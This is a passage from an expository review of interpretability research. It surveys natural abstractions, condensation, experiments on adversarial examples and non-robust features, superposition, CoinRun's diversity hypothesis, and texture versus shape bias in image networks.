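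A person could read the exact pixel values off a computer, which would remove the disagreement about the observables. But if they then described the image only in terms of visible objects and lighting, they would leave the correlation between the halves unexplained. In this example ε_med would be about 1 bit, so the bound would hold even if they knew nothing about the texture. A person who used statistics to account for all of the correlation would necessarily have the information about the texture. This suggests that people can use science to learn about some features they cannot see, although having the information is not the same as having a usable concept.

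### Objections to the theory

One of Chan and colleagues' main objections is that a representation can contain information without making it understandable. Their extreme example is a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message in a way that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to anyone who needs to read it. *Natural Latents* has the same problem, because Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's even if nobody could ever compute that function. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) makes a similar criticism of information theory, which can characterise the distinctions a representation preserves but not how the resulting concepts combine. Wentworth agreed with Chan and colleagues' objection and replied that it had become the main thing he was working on. The objection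 still applies to the 2025 theorem, which measures translation by entropy alone.

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gave a less extreme example. The commenter drew dots on a plane from two overlapping sources, then warped the plane in a smooth, reversible way. The visible clusters disappeared, but one could still work out fairly reliably which source each dot had come from. The commenter's point was that a concept can survive a change in how the data are laid out. The example also supports the other side, since the commenter conceded that the pattern was too hard for the human visual system to recover. A network might have exactly the concept that people would use, but in a form they can't interpret.

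Chan and colleagues also object that the results depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose that two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. The position of either particle then tells you roughly where the other is, so the information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in their example those two quantities share no information. Similarly, a regular texture appears in every patch of an image, but it may show up in just one wave if the image is described as a sum of waves.

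Wentworth answers that some divisions are much better than others because physical causes act locally. Variables that each mix five distant regions of space, for example, would be an odd choice. Locality favours dividing an image into patches. One critic replied that physicists use the centre of mass of many particles all the time, and it also mixes distant regions.

Wentworth's earlier result, the Telephone Theorem, had a different weakness. It described which information survives over an infinite distance, but a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away and not to anyone in another galaxy. *Natural Latents* addresses this objection with a theorem that applies to finite systems and states the size of the errors.

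More seriously, no theorem shows that learners will choose natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it should suit a system that can pass on only limited information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit a system that cannot rely on any single input. A comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that a proof of convergence may need assumptions about the loss function and the learning algorithm. Networks are apparently less likely than human perception to treat similar inputs similarly, which makes adversarial examples possible.

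*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses other possible reasons for convergence. Training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations can perform many tasks than can perform one. The paper also aims for results that hold when models learn from slightly different datasets, a more realistic assumption than exact agreement on the observables.

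In 2023, Chan and colleagues considered the experimental evidence mixed. Image networks often developed similar internal circuits, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found that networks learning the same algebraic tasks acquired different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and order of training data. Chan and colleagues concluded that the theorems should carry little weight in deciding whether the main claims are true. Wentworth largely agreed, and conceded that he had put it too strongly when he once wrote that it was "basically proven" that a much smaller summary captures the information relevant far away.

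### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat published the theory of condensation in 2025 to explain how to divide information into separate concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to organising the notebooks at an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the equations should go in a notebook of their own, tagged with both subjects. If they were copied into each subject's notebook, the clerk would fetch them twice for a visitor who asked about both. If everything were in one large notebook, the clerk would have to fetch all of it to answer even a simple question.

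In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are "given" variables. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the notebooks fetched contain exactly as much information as the answers. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same givens approximately correspond. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one notebook holds everything the observables share.

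Gillen and Chiang illustrate the theory with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters arranged in two groups. One model predicts each point from all the points before it. It describes the full set perfectly but is inefficient for answering questions about a few of the later points. A model with separate variables for the centres of the clusters, the centres of the groups and the clusters' common shape does much better on most subsets. The method works well here because even a single point gives a fairly good idea of where its cluster is.

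Condensation guarantees a match only for a notebook taken together with all the more general notebooks above it, so two agents can still divide the material differently between levels. Demski notes that the notebook on fluid mechanics may be impossible to understand without the one on differential equations. Similarly, a specialised feature may look uninterpretable to a researcher who has not yet found the more general features it depends on.

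Demski also points out that a good condensation doesn't always exist. One example is a set of three bits, the third of which records whether the first two match. No two bits share any information, but any two determine the third, so no set of notebooks can be perfect for every combination of questions. The theory also ignores the amount of computation required, so scrambled information remains a problem. *Condensation & Relevance* (2026) notes that condensation and natural latents both assume that the agents already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. *Research Directions in Condensation* describes continuing work on almost perfect condensation and on a version based on algorithmic information, which uses description lengths instead of probabilities.

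*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that a learner can identify the hidden concepts behind a dataset, without assuming what form those concepts take, if the classes in the data are diverse enough. When the classes are less diverse, the guarantee covers only some of the concepts. This result fits the enforced-invariance view better than Wentworth's theory does, because whether a learner finds the right concepts depends on how varied its data are.

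### Different senses and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when systems converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. Two systems could explore the same world with the same goals, but one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. The first may form a concept of blue that the second lacks. Defenders of the hypothesis would presumably attribute this difference to the cameras, but they would then be conceding that convergence requires similar senses.

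The essay makes the same argument about goals, using a game on a six-by-six pixel grid. One player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white border around a black square. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "inner square". If the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical concepts.

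Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the systems agree on the observables. The systems in the two-camera example don't, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows how much the theorem depends on that assumption. In reply to the essay, Wentworth accepted that learners need to share most of their environment but denied that they need the same senses. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. This is a good reason to think people can acquire concepts their senses don't supply. It is less reassuring about the features of today's networks, because discovering radio waves took centuries of science.

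Another commenter objected that deafblind people can use all the concepts that others use, citing Helen Keller, who learned to speak through her remaining senses. This also supports the claim that concepts are learnable, but it is weaker evidence that learners converge on them unaided, because Keller's teachers already knew the concepts.

Wentworth agreed that differences in goals are a fair test, and said that if systems with different goals or constraints did not converge, that would count against the hypothesis. But he added that the test applies only to systems that are under pressure to develop general abilities and have actually developed them. He expects narrower systems to draw on the same discrete set of natural abstractions, though they may use different subsets of it. On his account, a system can avoid natural abstractions only by simulating the world in minute detail, which takes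 an enormous amount of computation, or by using concepts that give wrong answers.

The pixel game is too simple to test this, because neither player needs general abilities. But as with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle, defenders can dismiss any counterexample unless researchers fix the required level of ability in advance.

One reply to the essay modified the game so that both players share a board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the player who cares about halves would also need the concept of a border. By the same reasoning, an AI system that deals with people has good reason to learn their concepts. People who need to predict the system also have a reason to learn its concepts, though they may not be able to.

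*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats natural latents as one important source of convergence when the world itself supplies a stable summary, but denies that they determine which concepts a particular learner will use. A commenter replied that the relevant pressures are almost universal, since practically every learner needs to predict well and save time and memory. The commenter conceded that if convergence required more than this, the hypothesis would no longer be strong enough to be interesting.

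### Whether AI systems will pass through human concepts

Some researchers expect AI systems to become easier to interpret as they approach human ability, because they will start to use human concepts. A critic in a forum discussion objected that this ranks concepts on a single line from worse to better. If concepts can vary in many ways, a network could go from poor concepts to excellent ones without ever using ones close to human concepts. The critic added that the world might contain many categories that are as useful as "tree" but that the human mind cannot grasp, and people would not know.

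Defenders replied that the world largely determines such concepts, and that even aliens would notice trees if they paid attention to the Earth. They had more trouble with "betrayal", which depends on how human minds work, though an AI system that deals with people would probably need the concept too. The number of possible concepts matters less than how many of them are efficient and accurate enough to be worth learning, and neither side had a way to count those.

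The critic suggested a way to test whether the strange concepts in image networks are just immature versions of human ones. If they are, young children should have similarly strange concepts. If the networks' concepts differ from children's without being uniformly better or worse, there is probably more than one way to become competent. The critic also warned that a system could be hard to understand even if only a third of its concepts were beyond people.

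Wentworth expects that any unfamiliar concepts AI systems use will still be of a kind that people can use, at least until the systems run on hardware powerful enough to handle concepts too large for a human brain. The theorem on natural latents does not determine where that point lies, because it puts no limit on the size of a latent. The temperature of a gas is a single number, but a list of a million numbers could also satisfy mediation and redundancy.

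## Experiments that find predictive patterns people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence that ordinary collections of photographs contain real patterns like the hypothetical faint texture in the discussion of natural latents. They trained networks on images whose labels matched only invisible changes to the images, and the networks then classified normal photographs much better than chance. Other researchers have reproduced this result but disagree about what the networks learned.

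### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over all images. A feature is robustly useful if it still matches the label after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ that the rules permit:

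E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on average, but an adversary can change the input to make that correlation negative, so that the feature points to the wrong label. The permitted changes are usually too small for people to notice.

For example, suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average one grey level brighter than normal in pictures of cats and one level darker in pictures of dogs, and that each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 50 levels. Guessing from a single pixel is then right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of half a level, so guessing from the average is right about 98% of the time. The average's usefulness is about 0.89. An adversary can change this to −0.89 by darkening every pixel by two levels in the cat pictures and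 brightening every pixel by two levels in the dog pictures, and nobody looking at the pictures would notice.

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible, but their formulas define only brittleness. A brittle feature can still be comprehensible. For example, anyone can understand average brightness, even if they can't see a difference of two grey levels.

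The definition also depends on which changes people consider small. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which a classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of data. The classifier measures a change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction, while the limit on the adversary's changes is the same in every direction. A change within that limit can therefore be very large by the classifier's measure if the data vary little in that direction. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people chose the standard by which the features are fragile.

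### Removing features from the training images

To test whether fragile features come from the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" training set. They started with a network trained on adversarial examples to resist small attacks. For each photograph in the original set, they picked another at random and adjusted it until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the first. They gave the adjusted image the first photograph's label. In principle, this preserves the features that the robust network uses and makes all others useless for predicting the label, because the random starting image has nothing to do with the label.

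They then trained a new network on these images in the usual way. It scored 85.4% on the ordinary test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under a weak attack it scored 48.2%, while a network trained the same way on the original photographs scored 4.5%.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The adjusted images mostly looked like the random starting images, so their labels seemed wrong. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but less than 1% of photographs altered to fool it. The procedure did not limit the size of the adjustments, so some of the useful patterns may have been visible to people.

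### Training on images that look mislabelled

The next experiment did limit the changes. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target label for each photograph, altered the photograph very slightly until a standard network gave it that label, and stored it under that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "horse". They trained a network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

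One version chose the target labels at random, and the other used a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one on the list. Both versions used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups of animals.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
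| Altered, with labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The fixed rule provides the better evidence, because under it everything people can see in the training images is paired with the wrong label. If every training image that looks like a dog is labeled "horse", a network that learns what dogs look like will label real dogs as horses. It can do well on real photographs only if it learns the patterns that the alterations added and those patterns also occur in unaltered photographs of the right class. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing useful from them.

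Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, which are the ones a network relying on visible features would give, and it matched only 16.2% of them. When they used a robust network to make the alterations, a new network trained on the altered images matched 65.5% of the shifted labels and only 5.8% of the true ones. Small changes do not easily alter a robust network's predictions, so these alterations added few invisible patterns for the new network to learn.

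The result with random labels is less conclusive. Gabriel Goh's comment *Robust Feature Leakage* showed that small alterations can also carry faint traces of robust features. A network may learn from these traces when the labels are random, because the visible content of each photograph is then unrelated to its label. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the randomly labelled set, the new network scored 25.2%, which roughly indicates how much the traces might contribute. With the fixed rule, the original visible features are much stronger than the traces and work against them.

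Eric Wallace also suggested that the second network might simply be copying the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that it was copying features, but that this could help with new photographs only if the features were useful. In their example, one network labels a horse on a green background as a frog, and a second network trained on its mistakes could learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true. But green is easy to see, so learning from wrong labels alone does not show that a pattern is invisible; the alterations must also be small.

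### What the usual training goal rewards

In Ilyas and colleagues' formal account, the usual training goal favors features by how useful they are for prediction, regardless of whether they are robust. A tail or a pair of ears therefore has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see. They infer that developers who want networks to be both robust and interpretable will have to build human preferences into the training. This inference is close to the enforced-invariance view.

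What a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its training goal. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset can contain useful non-robust features that only some architectures can learn. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had made by attacking a network called ResNet-50. Attacks designed for ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. This suggests that different networks learn some of the same invisible patterns, though these patterns could still be accidents of the collection of photographs.

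### Problems with the definition

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in a linear classifier that separates photographs of trucks from photographs of frogs. Goh broke the photographs down into patterns of variation, from coarse to fine. The finer patterns were less robust but also less useful, and none was clearly both useful and non-robust.

However, Goh could construct useful non-robust features in two ways. The first adds up many fragile patterns that are almost useless individually, as in the 10,000-pixel example. The second mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For instance, a feature could respond to the shape of a dog's ears plus some faint speckle unrelated to dogs. It would predict the label because of the ears, but an adversary could reverse it by changing the speckle.

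If all non-robust features were mixtures like this, networks would have found no new predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the fixed-rule experiment rules this out. An attack on the mixture would alter the speckle and leave the ears unchanged, so the second network would learn to associate dogs' ears with the wrong label. It would then fail on real photographs, but the networks in the experiment did not. This is a good defence of the experiment, but Ilyas and colleagues agreed that the definition needs more work.

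Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all the real data. The case for useful patterns that people cannot see therefore depends on the experiments.

### Attacks that exploit a single network

Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran altered images so that one network gave the target label while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still gave the correct one. These attacks fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks of the same size fooled the intended network 99.6% of the time and a new one 52.1% of the time.

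Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new attacks. The second network matched 75.9% of the shifted labels and 2.5% of the true ones. It had therefore learned what the images looked like and almost nothing from the alterations, which exploited quirks specific to the first network.

In the control for this experiment, which used ordinary attacks, Nakkiran's second network matched 40.4% of the shifted labels and 23.7% of the true ones, so it relied more on visible features than on invisible ones. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite. With another type of attack, Nakkiran's figures were 27.3% and 33.2%. Networks can evidently learn from invisible patterns even when visible ones are available, but which kind they rely on more depends on the details of the experiment.

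Nakkiran produced fragile networks from data with no obvious non-robust features. The images were entirely black or entirely white apart from a little noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule could classify them correctly even after very large changes. But a change about 90 times smaller fooled a network on almost every test image if it had been trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Stopping the training early prevented this, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

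Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw the results as further evidence that an attack fools many networks when it alters features the networks share.

More recent work suggests that both kinds of attack are common. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) checked whether attacks on one network also changed the predictions of four others with the same architecture. When the alterations were very small, many successful attacks affected only the intended network. Above a certain size, most attacks altered features that the other networks also used. Crawford and colleagues then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images. Ordinary attacks still produced the target label 95% of the time. Attacks designed to affect only one network lost their effect,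 and about 86% of those images went back to their original label.

All of these networks had the same architecture and training data, so comparing them can identify quirks of a single training run but not quirks of how the data were collected.

### Invisible details of visible patterns

A pattern could be too faint to see and still belong to something people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give the texture of a dog's nose as an example. The texture is a good sign of a dog, and a small alteration can destroy it, but it is also part of a larger pattern that people know well. The alteration may look like random noise because it is the easiest way to change the network's answer, and it need not resemble what the network normally responds to.

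To test this idea, Springer and colleagues trained networks on apparently mislabelled images, so that they would rely on non-robust features. They then tested the networks on robustified photographs, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance.

With random labels, the CIFAR-10 networks scored between 21% and 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. With the fixed rule, which controls for leakage, they scored only 11% to 14%. The fixed-rule results were clearer on the nine groups of animals, where networks scored 22% to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. Springer and colleagues conclude that at least some non-robust features respond to parts of larger patterns that people can interpret. If so, people might understand these features by studying those patterns.

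This conclusion depends on the robustified photographs containing no useful non-robust features, but Crawford and colleagues found that robustified sets still contain some. The networks in the 2021 experiment might therefore have scored above chance by using invisible patterns unrelated to noses or ears. The conclusion remains plausible, but the experiment does not establish it.

Springer and colleagues also found that standard networks share more features with slightly robust networks than with one another. A standard network scored 58.3% on photographs rebuilt from another standard network's features, but 79.9% when a slightly robust network's features were used. Since robust features tend to be easier for people to interpret, this gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. But the score fell again for the most robust networks.

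### Features under other training goals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help networks with different training goals. Predicting labels is not enough, because a network can learn to rely on a meaningless mark if someone adds it to every image in one class. Li and colleagues extracted robust and non-robust features from networks trained to predict labels, and built a separate training set from each type.

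They then trained networks on each set with four goals. One was to predict the labels, as before. The other three did not use labels:

- giving similar representations to altered copies of the same image
- filling in missing parts of an image
- removing noise that the researchers had added

Li and colleagues then used a simple linear classifier to predict the labels from each network's representations. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached when the network had trained on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Features extracted from networks with the other training goals didn't transfer well either. Attacks transferred well between architectures that shared a training goal but poorly between networks with different goals, even when the architecture was the same.

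Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training goal, which would make them accidents of how developers choose to train networks. But a feature can keep predicting the label on new photographs without helping with every goal. Training a network to ignore added noise or differences between altered copies encourages it to discard faint details, even if those details are real signs of the class. The test shows which features a goal encourages, not whether the features would keep predicting the label under new conditions.

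This result therefore gives some support to both main views. Invisible features depend heavily on the training goal, as the enforced-invariance view would suggest, but the features that remain useful across goals are mostly ones people can see, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

### Superposition

Another explanation is that adversarial examples work because of how networks store features. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature as a direction in its activity. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attack can activate many of them together. If 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.1, the total effect on the target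 is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, the same as activating it fully.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. The evidence is less direct for ResNet18, a real image network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of its more robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to measure or change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there.

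Superposition is probably common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 classes with a 512-dimensional representation. The language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens.

If superposition is the main cause, the noise in an adversarial example could be a mixture that slightly activates many ordinary features, rather than a pattern that people lack a concept for. But it is then difficult to explain why networks can learn from apparently mislabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain combinations of useful features, but they also describe the features under attack as unrelated to the target except for their overlap with it. Unrelated features would not help a new network recognise the target class in real photographs. Superposition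 would be a better explanation if separate networks tended to pack their features together in similar ways, or if attacks also directly altered some useful features.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to reconstruct. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while networks with standard training sometimes kept all 100. This suggests that training networks to resist attacks reduces superposition by leaving them fewer features to store.

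Elimadi's experimental setup makes the result less surprising. The strong features were up to 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the total size of the input. An attack could therefore be several times larger than any weak feature, which made the weak features almost impossible to protect. Elimadi also notes that reconstructing artificial features is much simpler than classifying real images.

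*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a further explanation. It reports that the images a network confidently assigns to a class vary in far more dimensions than the natural images people assign to it. Many of the images the network accepts would look like nonsense to a person. On this account, the problem is more that networks' concept of a cat excludes too little than that they have found hidden signs of a cat.

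### Patterns in a collection and patterns in the world

Researchers now have good evidence that attacks can exploit both useful patterns and quirks of a single network. They still disagree about how many of the useful patterns are separate from anything people can see, and how widely those patterns hold. The patterns can mislead networks even on ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

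The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues cannot show how widely a pattern holds, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection. If photographers had used one type of camera for most of the ships and another for most of the frogs, traces of the cameras would predict the label in both sets.

Ilyas and colleagues made a partial check with CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that Recht and colleagues had designed to resemble the original. The network trained with the fixed rule scored 44% and the one trained with random labels scored 55%, so the invisible patterns were not limited to the original test images. But because the two sets are so similar by design, they could share many of the same accidental patterns.

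Medical images are a harder test. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. Networks trained only on non-robust features scored 59% on the tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% in detecting pneumonia (chance is 50%). Invisible patterns also seemed to improve accuracy beyond what the visible ones allowed, since a standard network scored 88.6% on the tissue slides and a network trained to resist attacks scored 76.1%.

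The order reversed when Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images with noise, blurring, contrast changes and other distortions. The standard network fell to 24.9% on the tissue slides, while the robust one scored 45.8%. Networks trained only on non-robust features fell almost to chance on every collection except the pneumonia X-rays, where they still did well.

By the definition of a spurious feature used here, most of these patterns are spurious for a hospital that has to work with distorted images. They may still be sound for one that always gets clear images, because distortion can hide real signs of disease. To tell faint signs of disease from accidents of how the images were collected, researchers would need equally clear images from hospitals that didn't contribute to the training data. Mouton and colleagues recommend testing on independently collected images, but have not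 yet done so.

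## Experiments that change the training data or the training goal

If networks form human-like features only where training requires them, changing the training data or goal should change which features people can interpret. In 2020, interpretability researchers tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies, circular saws and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could control how many different levels a network saw during training.

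### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers started with a network trained on a wide variety of levels, which failed only about 1 level in 200. In one of its middle layers they found features that responded to coins, saws, enemies and the edges of platforms. Features in other layers made much less sense. Those in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised combinations of colours, and those in later layers mixed several kinds of object in ways that were hard to decipher.

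CoinRun arranges its objects differently in every level, but it draws them from a small set of pictures and always follows the same few rules. The interpretable features were therefore about the arrangement of objects, the only level of abstraction at which the game varies much. The researchers proposed that people can usually interpret a network's features at some level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. They called this the diversity hypothesis.

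The "only if" part assumes that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. A network that sees only a few levels can memorise them, so training does not push it to learn general features. The researchers meant the "if" part less strictly. Diversity alone is not enough, because training does not push a network to learn features that are irrelevant to its task. But they suspected that a lack of diversity usually stops networks from generalising, in which case adding diversity should usually produce interpretable features.

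They also checked that one of the features did what its description suggested. When they edited the network's weights to remove the saw feature, the share of levels the network failed because of a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. This meets Freiesleben's requirement that removing part of a network should change the concept's role in its predictions. But making the saws invisible instead raised the figure to 32.2%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

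To test the hypothesis, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network without knowing how many levels the network had trained on. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
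| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so the networks trained on few levels had learned something that worked only on those levels. Interpretability and success on unseen levels rose together overall, but between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success rose by 11 percentage points while interpretability did not improve.

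The ratings were noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. That high score accounts for most of the dip at 300 levels, since the other three ratings at 100 levels average about 9%. The raters could also partly guess the number of levels, because a network that has memorised its levels makes smoother predictions of its own success. They stopped rating once the trend looked clear, which could have exaggerated it. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

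Another problem is that the raters judged both whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the network's predictions made sense. The networks trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and their features focused on irrelevant objects in the background. A feature that always responded to one piece of scenery would have lost marks on the second criterion even if the raters could describe it perfectly. By the definitions used here, it would be spurious but interpretable, like the snow behind the wolves. The experiment is therefore better evidence that variety removes spurious features than that it makes features easier to interpret. Separate scores for relevance and interpretability would have shown how much each contributed.

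The architecture also mattered. The researchers had cut the number of convolutional layers, which apply the same small detectors across the whole image, from twelve to five. In the larger network, the features that identified objects were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones.

### Variety that a network can ignore

The researchers also tried to make the early layers more interpretable by varying the game's appearance. They replaced its fixed pictures with randomly generated ones and, separately, added noise to the pixels. In both cases, feature visualisation still produced only featureless clouds of colour.

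Their explanation was that CoinRun requires little visual ability. Even with the new pictures, a network could play well by detecting a few small configurations of pixels. The added variety did not make these shortcuts fail, so training did not push the network to drop them. This suggests that diversity has to be judged relative to the task, which brings the hypothesis close to the enforced-invariance view. However, the researchers judged the change by feature visualisation instead of the ratings they had used before, so the features may have improved without the method showing it.

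Even 100,000 CoinRun levels leave some distinctions untested. The coin is always at the end of the level, and the player reaches it by moving right. Other researchers later found that agents trained on the game had learned to move right instead of pursuing the coin. The random layouts never required a network to distinguish these two goals, and a person who saw it respond to coins might easily have assumed that its goal was to reach them.

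### Texture and shape

Objects in photographs can similarly be recognized by different cues, such as shape and texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

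They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same architecture trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time. The original photographs had not produced this preference because local detail was usually enough to label them, so a network did not have to learn overall shape. In another test, a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of the repainted ones.

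Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They used large letters made of copies of a different small letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the bias toward texture did not seem to come from the architecture.

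Part of the preference for texture came from the usual practice of training on random crops of each photograph, which often cut off the object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, it reached 62.2%. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, but its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Texture was therefore useful for classifying photographs but unreliable for sketches. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the architecture or training goal had a smaller effect than these changes to the data.

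The networks' later layers also contained more extractable information about shape than the networks' answers reflected. A network can therefore represent a human-like feature but give it little weight, and a test of its answers alone would miss that feature.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute whether texture was ever the main cue. They point out that the "texture" in the combined pictures also contained colours and small pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

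Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same architecture kept 62% when trained with a modern procedure, which closed most of the gap with people.

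Networks trained for other purposes showed different patterns again. Those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture. The enforced-invariance view predicts this, since networks in each field apparently use whichever cues are useful in their data. These experiments show that training changes how much weight a network gives to cues such as elephant skin, pieces of outline and colour. They are not yet evidence about uninterpretable features, because people already understand these cues and have words for them.

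### Training that imitates infant vision

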